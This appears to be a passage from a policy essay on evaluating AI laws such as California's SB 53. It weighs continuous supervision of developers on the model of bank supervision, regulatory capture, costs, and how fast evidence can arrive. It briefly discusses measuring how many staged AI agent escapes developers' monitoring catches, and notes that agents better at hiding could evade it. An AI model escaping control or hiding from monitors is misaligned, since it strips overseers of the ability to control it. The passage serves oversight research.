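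Supervision would be useful to an evaluator mainly for the data it provides. Supervisors could record how many test runs took place, save logs before a rule changes, and note incidents that did not meet the legal definition. Most of this evidence is digital, so they would not need to be on site all the time. British bank supervisors, for example, do much of their work from their own offices. On-site work makes more sense for inspecting the models themselves, because sending copies to a regulator would create another place to steal them from.

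The most serious objection is regulatory capture. Supervisors who spend years with the same people at a company, and hope to work there one day, may come to share its views, and they have wide discretion over what to pursue. Bank regulators try to prevent this by moving staff every few years, making them wait before joining firms they supervised, and examining the same issue at several firms at once. Moving staff between developers would also give an evaluator the overlap needed to distinguish strict supervisors from bad developers. But the two-list method would fail if a team were captured, because the team would tend to record incidents that the company had already reported.

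Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect. Companies are more open with supervisors who keep their information confidential, but the public then has to trust that those supervisors act on it. The regulator could publish yearly figures for each developer, such as the share of staged escapes that the developer's monitoring caught, and give researchers access to older files once they are no longer commercially sensitive.

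Cost is less of an obstacle than it may appear. Five to ten developers with 15 to 20 supervisors each would require 75 to 200 people, in line with the estimate by Stein and colleagues that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for public auditing. Finding that many people who understand frontier models, and paying them enough to stay, may be harder than funding the posts. Fees from developers could cover the cost, though a flat fee would favour the largest. One expert told Fortune that the stricter rules OpenAI has asked for could likewise hinder its competitors.

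Supervisors also depend on the company to organise information for them, since 20 people can't read everything a developer's systems produce. Supervision has a mixed record in finance. Close attention to individual banks did not prevent the 2008 crisis, and critics later argued that supervisors had missed risks arising from the links between banks. Continuous supervision of AI developers is therefore easier to justify as a way to collect evidence than as a proven way to prevent disasters. Because supervisors would be part of the regime, someone else should evaluate it.

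### Will the evidence arrive in time?

A sceptic could still call evaluation pointless because AI and its rules change faster than any method borrowed from nuclear or aviation safety can produce results. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. The paper presents SB 53 as a way out because the law generates evidence that later policies can use.

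The evidence so far supports the sceptic. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state's advisers proposed major changes in November, before the first annual summary of incidents had appeared. They based their proposals on a cyberattack that the law did not require OpenAI to report. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, and by then developers will have replaced today's models. If the definition of an incident changes in 2027, the 2026 figures will be a poor baseline.

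This is a convincing argument against waiting for an evaluation of a whole law, because accident counts, before-and-after studies of a statute and comparisons between jurisdictions would all take years. It is a much weaker argument against the faster methods. METR and Redwood Research needed weeks, staged escapes could give results within days, and a randomised comparison of two kinds of monitoring might take a few months.

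It is harder to know whether a result for one model will hold for the next. Monitoring that catches 95 percent of staged escapes by today's agents may catch far fewer by agents that are better at hiding. Developers would have to repeat the test for each major model, with the same scoring, so that a regulator could see the detection rate fall before an escape did serious harm. Incident counts also need to stay comparable when the law changes. If California widens its definition of an incident, it could require developers to mark which incidents would also have qualified under the old one. This would add one line to each report and allow the series that began in 2026 to continue.
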